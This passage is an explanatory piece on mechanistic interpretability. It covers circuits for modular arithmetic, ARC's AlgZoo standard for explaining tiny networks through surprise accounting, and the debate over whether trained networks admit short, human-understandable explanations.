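*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis from modular addition to other group operations, such as combining permutations. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for modular addition. For example, a network could average the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies along the angle $w(a+b)/2$ or directly opposite, so doubling its angle gives $w(a+b)$. But when the two points are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and the result is unreliable.

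Multiplication seemed much harder to explain. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained to multiply used all the frequencies about equally, and didn't attempt a full interpretation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that this apparent lack of structure came from analyzing the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one well-chosen number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which is 5. (The ordinary product is 12, which leaves 5 after division by 7.) When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, multiplication becomes addition on a circle, and the network again uses only a few frequencies.

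### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Nanda and colleagues derived the algorithm but measured the network's accuracy by running it. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a set of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters and a stricter standard for explaining them. ARC's *AlgZoo* defines an explanation as an estimate of a network's accuracy that comes from reasoning about its weights, without trying out examples. The largest network that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

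They judge such estimates in two ways. One is to compare them with random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. This is a demanding test because sampling works well. For a network that is right 95% of the time, 10,000 random examples usually give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

The other way is *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits how much the explanation leaves to chance. Relying on a fact about the weights that had an even chance of being true adds one bit, and relying on one with a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. Any remaining gap between the estimate and the real accuracy adds more. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights.

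#### The ten-parameter network

The networks that ARC has studied most read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. The smallest has two hidden units and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it has to find the smaller one. A version with weights chosen by hand shows how this can work. After the first number, its units hold

$$\text{ReLU}(x_0), \qquad \text{ReLU}(-x_0)$$

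The first minus the second is always $x_0$. At the next step, the network subtracts this difference from $x_1$ for one unit and does the opposite for the other:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0), \qquad \text{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$$

The logit for the first position is the first of these minus the second, which is $x_1 - x_0$, and the logit for the other position is $x_0 - x_1$. The smaller number always gets the larger logit, so this version is always correct.

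The trained network is almost the same. The difference between its logits is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and their values depend on which of six regions of the input plane the input is in. In four regions, knowing which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger is enough to prove that the label is right. In the other two, which contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, $a_0$ and $a_1$ should be equal, and training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

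That small difference tilts the boundary between the labels by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions. The inputs that the network gets wrong therefore fill two thin wedges with a total angle of 1/2,048. ARC's test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate should be

$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2{,}048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples to show this.

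The explanation uses about 40 bits. Of these, 14 go to checking the signs of the ten parameters and whether four of them are larger than 1 in absolute value, 4 to comparing $a_0$ with $a_1$ in four regions, and 22 to their near-equality in the other two. ARC says this total "plausibly matches" the amount of optimisation that went into the weights. Nobody has measured that amount directly, so the claim of full understanding rests partly on judgement.

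#### Where the method stops

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Best version built by hand | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units, 2 numbers | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Full |
| 4 units, 3 numbers | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 16 units, 10 numbers | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 units | Partial |

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking each one soon becomes impractical. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for the 32-parameter network. This wasn't enough for the 432-parameter network, so ARC looked for meaningful units instead.

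They found some. Call two of the units $p$ and $q$. When a new number $x$ arrives, they change approximately as follows:

$$p \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(p + q), \qquad q \leftarrow \text{ReLU}(x - p - q)$$

If the network starts from 0 and reads 3, 1 and 5, the pair $(p, q)$ goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2). The sum $p + q$ is always the largest number so far (or 0, if all of them are negative), and $q$ is how far the latest number exceeded the previous largest. Three more units use $p$ and $q$ to keep track of the largest number with one of the recent numbers left out. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest.

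The other 11 units have many strong connections and no such simple description. ARC could build a better network out of units like the five it understood, but couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one. It also couldn't use what it knew to estimate the accuracy well. An estimate as good as one from sampling would be a "major research breakthrough".

Volunteers have since made some progress on this network. One found a simple formula that describes four of the units well in terms of the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that almost any ablation badly damages accuracy, so no small circuit stands out. The same volunteer found that the network becomes 100% accurate if every number except the largest two is set to zero. For most inputs, the pattern of active ReLUs is also fairly stable once a large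 number has arrived, so the remaining steps can be treated as one linear calculation. These are discoveries about the mechanism, but they rely largely on observing the network, and neither volunteer had derived its accuracy from the weights.

### Explanatory optimism and its critics

People who hope to explain much larger networks can argue that there is always an explanation to find and that we just need better tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this hope as the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which people could not understand with any amount of effort or translation.

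Their case for taking the principle seriously begins with generalisation. A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up some regularity in its training data, which a shorter description can capture. They say explicitly that they aren't arguing that the principle is true, and they leave others to define a "suitable kind" of intelligence. But they argue that research of this kind needs at least the weak form to be true, since people can't explain a network whose important parts they can't understand. This gives researchers a reason to want the weak form to be true, but it isn't evidence for it.

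Lillicrap and Kording doubted in 2019 that trained networks can be compressed into short accounts. Casper's other challenge supports their doubt. It used a transformer much like the one for modular addition, trained on half of all pairs of numbers. The secret rule for labelling the pairs combined two curved boundaries, a remainder after division by 8, and some conditional adjustments. The network labelled 97.27% of the unseen pairs correctly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how it labelled them, but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from the network because it hadn't learned the rule. It seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby ones.

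Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" and took it as a warning. If networks mostly interpolate, it is a mistake to look for neat algorithms like the one for modular addition, and examples chosen for their neatness will make the search look more promising than it is. This is a fair objection to inferring a neat algorithm from good generalisation alone, because this network interpolated and still generalised well. But one network is weak evidence about networks in general, and this rule was so arbitrary that there was little reason to expect training to favour it over interpolation.

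The case also shows that a network can be understandable without having a short description. People understood the interpolating network in the sense that they could say what its parts did, but they couldn't replace it with a few lines of code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding closely to compression, so by their standard this should count as at most a partial success. It may still satisfy someone who only wants to know how the network works.

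Failure to find a short explanation is also only weak evidence that none exists. The multiplying networks appeared to use every frequency until someone changed the coordinates. A similar change may explain the 11 unexplained units in ARC's network, although that network was trained to find the second largest of ten numbers, which doesn't obviously require a hidden trick.

The clearest successes all involve tasks for which people already knew a short exact method, such as adding numbers modulo 113, finding the smaller of two numbers, and Casper's labelling of MNIST, which followed a one-sentence rule. No such method is known for telling a handwritten 3 from an 8. The bilinear classifiers suggest what an account of ordinary digit recognition might look like. If each digit needs a handful of eigenvectors, say five, the account would consist of 50 pictures of 784 pixels each, or 39,200 numbers.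 A person can learn something by looking through 50 pictures, but they are still far from a rule that anyone could state in words.
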